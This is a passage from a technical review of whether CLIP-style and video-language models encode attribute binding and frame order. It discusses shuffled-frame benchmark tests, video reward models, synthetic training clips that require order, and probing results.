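| ARO: relations | 63% | 59% | 82% | 81% |
| ARO: original COCO caption among five | 48% | 32% | 81% | 86% |
| SugarCrepe: words exchanged | 62% | 69% | 74% | 75% |

The matrix does about as well as NegCLIP, which changed all of CLIP's 151 million parameters. This suggests that NegCLIP's fine-tuning mainly made the matching of images and captions use information that CLIP already represented. But SugarCrepe's objection applies to the large gains on ARO, since a matrix can also learn to give odd captions lower scores. On SugarCrepe, the matrix closes about a third of the gap between CLIP and people, and more than half of that improvement appears without any rearranged captions. The synthetic datasets therefore make the remaining problem look easier than it is.

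#### Whether a shared space can represent binding

Some researchers think the failure is unavoidable. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that a space like CLIP's cannot satisfy several reasonable requirements at once. One of them is that pictures of a red car and a black car should be closer together than pictures of different objects. Under its conditions, an attribute shifts the vectors of two different objects in the same way. If we write r and b for the shifts due to red and blue, and c and s for cube and sphere, a red cube with a blue sphere gives

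(c + r) + (s + b)

and a blue cube with a red sphere gives (c + b) + (s + r), which is the same total.

The proof depends on the attribute and the object combining by addition. Suppose each object also contributes the product of its two values. With r = 1, b = 2, c = 3 and s = 4, the values sum to 10 in both scenes. The products add 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11 for the red cube and blue sphere, but 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 for the blue cube and red sphere, so the totals are 21 and 20. This resembles the general form of a permutation-invariant function. The sum ignores the order of the objects, but applying a suitable φ to each object before summing preserves which attributes belong together.

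CLIP's vectors have some of this structure. Uselis and colleagues estimated a vector for each object, such as "red cube", by averaging the vectors of all the scenes that contained it. The sum of two objects' vectors approximated the vector of the scene containing both well, explaining 90% of the variation for text and 75% for images in PUG:SPARE. They could also edit a scene's vector by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's, and probes identified the edited scene correctly at least 94% of the time.

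Subtracting only the separate colours and shapes stopped probes from detecting which attributes were present, but the probes still identified the objects with 99% accuracy for text and 85% for images. Subtracting the whole objects reduced those accuracies to 4% and 1%. These interventions show where the information used by the probes is located, but they do not show that CLIP's matching score uses it.

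CLIP seems to lack a rule for building these object vectors that carries over to new combinations. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its colours and shapes. For objects missing from the training data, the predicted image vectors usually contained the right attributes, but they contained the right objects less than 20% of the time. If the image and text encoders each use their own arbitrary vector for each combination, their vectors are unlikely to match for combinations that were rare in training.

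Having two encoders and a shared space does not by itself cause the failure. Uselis and colleagues trained such models from scratch on artificial scenes written as lists of symbols. With 400 possible objects, a model had to be trained on about half of them before it could recognise the rest reliably, but with 2,500 or more, about 30% to 40% was enough. In the models that succeeded, products of attribute values approximated the vectors well. However, the training included false descriptions with swapped attributes, so the results are evidence of what contrastive training can achieve with suitable examples, not of what models learn from web captions.

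### Event sequences: one label score, different contents

Representations can differ in ways that label accuracy doesn't show, even when no second encoder is involved. In *MLEM*, Moskvoretskii, Osin and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent encoders on event sequences without labels, using two methods. The contrastive method cuts each sequence into pieces and trains the encoder to place the vectors of two pieces close together if they come from the same sequence and far apart if they don't. The generative method trains a decoder to reproduce all the events, one after another, from the encoder's vector.

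These goals encourage encoders to keep different information. The contrastive method matches pieces of one customer's history from different times, so it trains the encoder to keep whatever stays the same about the customer and does little to preserve what changes. The generative method trains the encoder to keep anything that helps predict the next event. Moskvoretskii and colleagues froze the encoders and trained separate linear probes to predict a label for the whole sequence and the category of the next event.

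| Dataset and label | Label, contrastive | Label, generative | Next event, contrastive | Next event, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao: payment in the next week | 0.680 | 0.689 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| ABank: default by a bank customer | 0.678 | 0.753 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Age: cardholder's age group | 0.623 | 0.610 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The label scores are AUCs for Taobao and ABank and accuracies for Age, and the next-event scores are all accuracies. On Taobao, the two encoders have nearly equal label scores, and the contrastive one is slightly ahead when the probe uses decision trees, at 0.686 to 0.684. But the generative vectors give correct predictions of the next event more than 1.5 times as often as the contrastive ones. Anyone who compared the encoders only on the label would conclude that they had learned much the same thing.

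A shuffle test on the label would not have revealed the difference either. Shuffling the events lowered the Taobao label score by 0.15% for the contrastive encoder and 0.29% for the generative one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude from such results that current methods make poor use of sequence. That conclusion is too strong for the generative encoder, because they shuffled events only when testing whole-sequence labels. Shuffling made both encoders much worse on simulated pendulums, where the label was the pendulum's length, so they could represent order when the data required it.

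The generative encoder's forecasts may be better because its vectors kept more information about the latest clicks, so they don't prove that it learned complex dynamics. Repeating the forecasts with all but the last few events shuffled would show how much they depend on the order of earlier events.

On hospital records from PhysioNet 2012, a different encoder does better on each of the two measures. The contrastive encoder predicted patients' deaths better, with an AUC of 0.819 against 0.759, but predicted the time of the next measurement less well, with a squared error of 1.05 against 0.93. Choosing an encoder by its label accuracy here would mean choosing the one that had learned less about the timing of events.

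## Video-language models and shuffled frames

A video-language model takes a video and a question about it and writes an answer. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested such models with shuffled frames. They give examples of questions that can be answered without knowing the frame order, training that never rewarded models for using the order, and motion information that does not reach the answer.

### How frame order reaches the answer

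Video-language models receive only a sample of a video's frames, often one or two per second. A vision encoder turns these frames into vectors, a projector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, distinguish encoders that process frames mainly one at a time from encoders that compare frames. With the first kind, the language model has to infer movement from a series of still images.

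The language model can get the order of the frames from the sequence in which they arrive, from a time written before each frame, or from position indices attached to the frames' vectors. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, found that two models with similar scores use different sources. He played clips backwards but kept each frame's original position index. In one example, the background changed from pink to blue in the original clip, and so from blue to pink in the reversed one. Qwen3-VL followed the order of the frames and answered "from blue to pink", while Molmo2 followed the indices and answered "from pink to blue". When the indices matched the reversed order, Molmo2 described the backward clip correctly.

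The difference fits the models' designs. Qwen3-VL has a causal mask, so the order in which frames arrive matters even without position indices. In Molmo2, frames attend to each other in both directions, so the indices are the only source of order apart from the written times. If shuffled frames kept their original indices, Molmo2 could largely undo the shuffle, just as a model can sort shuffled events by their timestamps. Most studies shuffle the frames before they enter the model, which gives them new indices.

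### Single frames and shuffled frames

Researchers trained networks on frame order before video-language models existed. In 2016, Misra, Zitnick and Hebert taught networks to detect whether frames were in the right order. In 2019, Price and Damen reversed videos of things opening to obtain examples of things closing. A model that ignores frame order cannot tell opening from closing in such videos, though a single frame is enough to tell swimming from eating spaghetti. By 2022, research on video question answering had shown that models could answer many questions from one frame, from shuffled frames or from the question's wording alone.

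Single-frame and shuffled-frame tests measure different things, as Rahman's results for Qwen3-VL on the TempCompass benchmark illustrate. The table shows how many points the model gained when it was given the whole video instead of one frame, and when the frames were in order instead of shuffled.

| Subject of the question | Whole video over one frame | Correct order over shuffled |
|---|---|---|
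| Change in an attribute, such as colour | 52 | 37 |
| Order of events | 21 | 30 |
| Direction | 19 | 12 |
| Speed | 11 | 1 |
| Action | 5 | 1 |

Models need several frames to answer speed questions, but the order of the frames hardly matters, perhaps because a fast car covers more ground than a slow one in any order. For questions about the order of events, the first column is misleadingly low because the single frame was always the first one, which shows what happened first. The action questions are a poor test of video understanding, since models answered about half of them correctly without any picture, compared with 29% for guessing.

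### Benchmarks and the models tested on them

*What Happens When* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, December 2025) reported that two LLaVA-OneVision models kept over 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. The table shows the eight benchmarks for which the paper lists exact ratios.

| Benchmark | Accuracy of the 7B model, intact | Share kept by the 7B model | Share kept by the 72B model |
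|---|---|---|---|
| LongVideoBench | 51.9% | 104% | 101% |
| VideoVista | 73.0% | 100% | 100% |
| EgoSchema | 60.1% | 99% | 99% |
| MVBench | 56.7% | 99% | 96% |
| TemporalBench | 60.5% | 97% | 96% |
| MLVU | 63.2% | 97% | 96% |
| TempCompass | 64.1% | 86% | 86% |
| TVBench | 45.3% | 84% | 83% |

These shares are inflated because they include answers a model could get right by guessing. Guessing on TVBench gives about 31.5% accuracy. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 45.3% to 37.9% with shuffled frames, so it lost 7.4 points of its 13.8-point lead over guessing. The claim that shuffling makes little difference is wrong on this benchmark, even for LLaVA-OneVision.

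Newer models lose more accuracy when the frames are shuffled. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ORDO*, shuffled the frames of nearly the same set of TVBench questions. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 56.1% to 37.6%, and Qwen3-VL-8B from 53.9% to 41.2%. With shuffled frames, Qwen3.5-9B was no better than LLaVA-OneVision, so its whole advantage on TVBench seems to depend on order. The small drop in the earlier study was therefore partly due to a weak model. On the first six benchmarks in the table, the small drops are more likely due to the questions, because the models scored well and lost almost nothing. Confirming this would require repeating the test with newer models.

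Other recent benchmarks depend more clearly on order. *TimeBlind* (2026) uses pairs of nearly identical videos and two questions whose answers differ between the videos. A model gets credit only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos, which guessing achieves 6.25% of the time. With shuffled frames, GPT-5 scored 3.0%. Luan and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B scored 25.0% with the frames in order and 6.7% with them shuffled.

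*Moment-Video* (2026) tests whether models notice brief events. On 1,000 questions, shuffling the frames lowered the accuracy of a Qwen 3.6 model from 27.3% to 19.4% and that of a Gemma 4 model from 24.4% to 19.2%. The accuracy of a model from the Intern family fell by only 2.4 points, but from a lower start of 17.8%. Shuffling reduced accuracy on questions that involved counting or describing events, but not on questions about whether an event was visible. These are among the newest models with published shuffle results, though none of the studies discussed here tested the leading closed models of autumn 2026.

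### When the video contradicts expectations

Ahn and colleagues also used conflict cases. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet instructional videos with three to six events and asked the models to put descriptions of the events in the order shown. In one video, someone arranges stones, lights pine needles and is left with ashes. The researchers then rearranged the events, so the ashes might come first.

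On one of two datasets, the models gave the correct order for 33% to 41% of the original videos but less than 3% of the rearranged ones. When a model was right about the original and wrong about the rearranged version, it gave the same order for both in 80% to 93% of cases. The question asked for the order in the video, so these were the models' errors. They relied on how such activities normally proceed.

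GPT-4o and Gemini could use the order of events in a video when the contents didn't suggest an order. Ahn and colleagues joined unrelated clips in their benchmark, VECTOR, and asked models to list the events in order. With four clips, GPT-4o got the entire list right 80% of the time and Gemini 78%, compared with 85% for people. The two models seem to have had some order information but given it less weight than the order the contents suggested.

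LLaVA-OneVision had a more basic weakness in ordering events. Its 7B model named 81% of the events in the four-clip videos but put only 53% in the right position, and it got the whole list right 23% of the time. With eight clips, it still named 80% of the events but placed only 29% correctly.

### Small changes and small samples

*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, April 2026) compared general video-language models with two networks that specialise in facial expressions. The comparison used 495 clips from MAFW, which covers 11 emotions, and 700 from DFEW, which covers seven. The table shows accuracy for the specialised networks and three of the seven general models.

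| Model | MAFW, intact | MAFW, shuffled | DFEW, intact | DFEW, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-DFER (specialised) | 39.2% | 33.5% | 60.9% | 52.3% |
| HiCMAE (specialised) | 44.0% | 37.8% | 62.1% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 27.3% | 27.3% | 46.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.1% | 32.7% | 58.4% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 38.2% | 63.3% | 61.2% |

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the general models' processing of videos as bags of frames to their architecture, but a Qwen3-VL model lost almost 13 points on TVBench when Luan and colleagues shuffled its frames, so the architecture can't be the reason. Sparse sampling is a more likely reason. The brief expressions Agarwal and colleagues study last a quarter to half a second, and Qwen2.5-VL's scores match those of their baseline with about one frame per second. At that rate, a brief expression appears in one frame at most, so the order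 of the frames reveals little about how it developed.

The specialised networks' drop in accuracy doesn't prove that recognising emotions requires frame order either. They were trained on intact clips from the same datasets and never retrained on shuffled ones, so their accuracy may have dropped because shuffled clips differed from their training data. On DFEW, Gemini was more accurate than both networks on intact clips, even though shuffling had little effect on its accuracy.

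The samples are large enough to detect losses of six to nine points but not much smaller ones. If shuffling changes whether the answer is correct for a tenth of the 700 DFEW clips, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy extends about 2.3 points either way. Gemini's 2.1-point loss could therefore be noise, and a real loss of one or two points in the Qwen models could go undetected.

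The problem of small samples is worse in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (Sadhu and Cooper, October 2026). Sadhu and Cooper trained four open models by reinforcement learning, using a program that checked each answer and gave a reward. Some models trained on questions about simulated collisions, some on tasks made from real videos, such as restoring the order of shuffled clips, and some on a mixture. The researchers then tested the original and trained models with ordered frames, shuffled frames and no frames.

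Of the 41 confidence intervals for the advantage of ordered frames, 38 included zero. As Sadhu and Cooper point out, this does not establish that order makes no difference. Half of the intervals were at least 10.2 points wide, so even if centred on zero they would include differences of about 5 points in either direction. The collision test had only 105 questions, and the two tests with real videos had about 300 each.

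All three intervals above zero came from the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-4B. If order never helped, about one of 41 intervals would still lie above zero by chance, so three is weak evidence that order helps. The largest advantage came after training on simulated collisions, when the model answered 35.2% of the collision questions correctly with ordered frames and 22.9% with shuffled ones. The interval for the difference runs from 2.7 to 22.0 percentage points.

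The training on simulated collisions rewarded correct answers, whether or not the model had used order to find them. It also raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the collision questions from 17.1% to 27.6% when the model was shown no frames, so some of what it learned was unrelated to the video, perhaps the answer format or which answers were common. The study therefore supports criticism of the training signal, but its tests were too small to determine how much the models used order.

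### Video reward models

Developers train video generators using reward models, which score the generated videos. If a reward model's scores don't depend on the order of events, this training cannot teach the generator to get the order right. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this by cutting generated videos into six segments and rearranging them so that no segment stayed in its place. A reward model had to score the original video higher than the rearranged one. The test used 1,000 videos with a lot of movement, since reordering a nearly still scene changes little.

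The best of nine reward models, VideoReward, chose the original in 60.8% of pairs. People chose it in all 45 pairs they judged. Two general models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, did about as well as VideoReward, at 58.9% and 57.1%. Showing VideoReward more frames raised its accuracy to at most 66.1%, while the two general models got worse. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about three points, so these models do respond to order, but only weakly.

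Some of the lowest scores are misleading. LiFT scored 11.9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it gave both videos the same score in most pairs and Li and colleagues counted ties as wrong. When it scored the two videos differently, it was right 43.0% of the time. PickScore, which scored 45.0%, rates each frame separately, so it has no direct way to use order.

Li and colleagues also compared the reward models' rankings on this test with their rankings on five published benchmarks. The correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.37, and none was significant. From this, they conclude that the benchmarks do not predict sensitivity to order. But with only nine models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.7 to be significant, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

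Their analysis of how the benchmarks work is more convincing. On three of the five, a predictor whose only input was which generator had made each video matched 74% to 78% of people's preferences and beat VideoReward. A reward model can therefore do well on these benchmarks by recognising the better generator, without using the order of events.

Training on pairs that included rearranged videos raised accuracy on new rearranged videos to 84.9% for one model and 89.5% for another. The architecture could therefore do the task, and the earlier training was the problem. But joining segments in the wrong order also creates sudden jumps, and the models may have learned to detect these jumps rather than the order of events. Testing them on reversed videos, which have no such jumps, would help show which they learned.

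### Training on labels that require order

Luan and colleagues designed training data in which frames without their order could not reveal the answer. For two labels c and c′, such as "speeding up" and "slowing down", they require that

P(B(V) | q, c) = P(B(V) | q, c′)

where B(V) is the bag of frames in video V and q is the question. Each bag is then equally likely under both labels. By Bayes' rule, seeing the bag leaves the odds between the labels unchanged, so an order-free model can do no better than always choosing the more common one. This is the opposite of a label for which the bag is sufficient.

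They met this condition mainly with pairs of videos in which one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a ball moves between positions 0 and 9, and the model sees four frames.

| Motion | Positions in order | Positions as a bag |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up to the right | 0, 1, 4, 9 | 0, 1, 4, 9 |
| Slowing down to the left | 9, 4, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 4, 9 |
| Speeding up to the left | 9, 8, 5, 0 | 0, 5, 8, 9 |
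| Slowing down to the right | 0, 5, 8, 9 | 0, 5, 8, 9 |

Each bag occurs once with each label. Luan and colleagues chose the direction at random because, if every ball moved to the right, the bag 0, 1, 4, 9 would always mean "speeding up", and a model could learn the label without using order.

Labels without a reversed partner needed other methods. Constant-speed videos had the same start, end and path as the others, though the spacing of the positions could still hint at the label. For counting repeated movements, an object moved back and forth across a fixed range 1 to 12 times in about 30 seconds, and the sampled positions were spread almost evenly over the range whatever the count.

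The researchers made 4,000 synthetic clips and used them to train small sets of added weights in the language model, leaving the vision encoder and projector unchanged. They also mixed in real videos, on which they trained the model to keep giving the same answers as before. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same clips with the frames shuffled. They tested all the copies on unshuffled videos, including those in TOMATO, a benchmark whose questions about movement are meant to be unanswerable from a single frame. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with results for the copies trained on shuffled clips in brackets.

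| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Molmo2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOMATO | +21.7 (+4.3) | +13.8 (−0.6) | +17.3 (+4.4) |
| TVBench | +5.6 (−1.1) | +4.2 (−2.4) | +3.1 (−1.0) |
| TempCompass | +5.6 (+0.8) | +3.0 (+0.1) | +0.6 (−0.4) |
| MotionBench | −2.3 (−1.0) | −1.3 (−0.2) | −0.5 (−2.3) |

Most of the improvement was on TOMATO, and MotionBench scores fell slightly. Luan and colleagues chose the synthetic movements with these four benchmarks in mind, so the results may overstate how widely the training helps. But accuracy also rose on two benchmarks they did not use in the design, including TimeBlind, where Qwen3.5-9B improved from 25.0% to 42.7%.

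TOMATO scores can rise a little without any use of order, because training on shuffled clips can teach a model which answers to consider without teaching it how to decide between them. On questions about changes in speed, the original Qwen3.5-9B rarely answered "accelerating" or "decelerating". After training on either ordered or shuffled clips, it chose one of these about two thirds of the time. When it did, the copy trained on ordered clips was right 96% of the time, and the copy trained on shuffled clips only 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

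#### Easy clues in the training data

The researchers also tested whether easier clues would stop a model from learning order, as the theory of gradient starvation suggests. In one version of the clips, features such as length and direction revealed many of the labels, but some still required order. Training on this version raised Qwen3.5-9B's average over the four benchmarks by 5.7 points, compared with 7.6 for the clean clips. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gains were 4.4 and 4.9 points. Training on questions that never required order changed the two models' averages by +1.9 and −1.4 points, respectively. The easy clues reduced the benefit but did not prevent learning, probably because enough of the other labels still required order.

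Removing the influence of easy clues from existing data worked less well. Luan and colleagues used synthetic clips from another project and adjusted the training so that the model gained little from answers an order-blind model could already predict. The model improved by 2.2 points on average, compared with 2.4 without the adjustment. Reducing the weight of easy clues does not help much if few labels depend on frame order.

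#### Shuffling the test videos

The original and trained models were then tested on shuffled and reversed videos.

| Model | TOMATO, intact | TOMATO, shuffled | TOMATO, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, original | 32.1% | 23.3% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 54.6% | 25.6% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 33.6% | 24.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained | 48.6% | 24.3% | 23.7% |

The original models lost about nine points under either change, and the trained ones lost 24 to 30, so the size of the gap on the same questions depended on the model's training. Nine points were probably most of what the original models had gained over guessing, which gives 24.4% on the velocity questions and 20.0% on the rotation questions. Their small loss is therefore weak evidence that TOMATO depends little on order.

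Lower accuracy on reversed videos could mean only that they confuse the model, so Luan and colleagues checked its wrong answers. For 457 questions, reversing the video turns one answer into another, such as "accelerating" into "decelerating". The trained Qwen3.5-9B chose the answer that fitted the reversed video in 54.5% of cases, compared with 19.9% for the original model. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 47.3% and 25.8%. The trained models therefore often answered according to the movement in the reversed video.

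### Motion information that does not reach the answer

To test whether the original models failed to detect changes in speed or detected them but failed to use them, Luan and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish accelerating from decelerating objects in 164 TOMATO clips. They probed the vectors for the video frames and the vector at the position where the model gives its answer. They also recorded which of the two answers the model ranked higher. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy, and the margin of error for the probes is about seven percentage points.

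| Model | Probe on frame vectors | Probe on answer vector | Model's own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, original | 84% | 83% early, 60% at the end | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 87% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 80% | at most 62% | not given |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained | 85% | 80% | 84% |
| Molmo2-8B, original | at most 61% | at most 66% | not given |
| Molmo2-8B, trained | 86% | 89% | 90% |

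The evidence is strongest for Qwen3.5-9B. Its answer vector contained the information in an early layer but had lost most of it by the last layer, and the model's own choice was no better than guessing. In this model, the failure is in the readout, the path from the representation to the answer.

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the evidence comes mainly from the frame vectors. The probe received these concatenated in the correct order, so it may have computed some of the change in speed itself by comparing frames. In Molmo2, which encodes each frame separately, the probes recovered little information before training. A probe on the vectors entering its language model scored only 53%, so the trained language model must itself have learned to extract the motion.

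The probes do not show which information the trained models use. When Luan and colleagues removed up to 16 of the directions the probes relied on, the models' choices changed by at most 1.2 points. The models may store the same information in several ways, or in a form a linear probe cannot detect.

In other models, information about frame order is lost before it reaches the language model. Han and colleagues tested whether models can tell if a video is playing forwards or backwards. People did this with 89.2% accuracy. Probes on three encoders that compare frames scored between 81.1% and 88.8%, while probes on encoders that process frames mainly one at a time scored about 50%. A complete video-language model, InternVideo2VL, scored 50.0% even after fine-tuning on the task, although a probe on one version of its encoder had scored 81.1%.

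To find where the information was lost, they connected that version of the encoder to a language model through different projectors. Accuracy stayed near 50% with a Q-Former, the type of projector InternVideo2VL uses, which condenses the video into a fixed number of vectors. It reached 95.1% with a simpler projector that kept separate vectors for each moment. When the projector was limited to 256 vectors, accuracy was 92.0% if it kept all the moments and 78.8% if it merged neighbouring moments to keep more detail within each picture.

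The encoder, like the projector, can be an obstacle. A later version of the encoder, trained to match videos with text as CLIP matches images with text, scored only 49.5% with a probe. If the encoder no longer represents the direction of time in a usable form, a different projector may not help.
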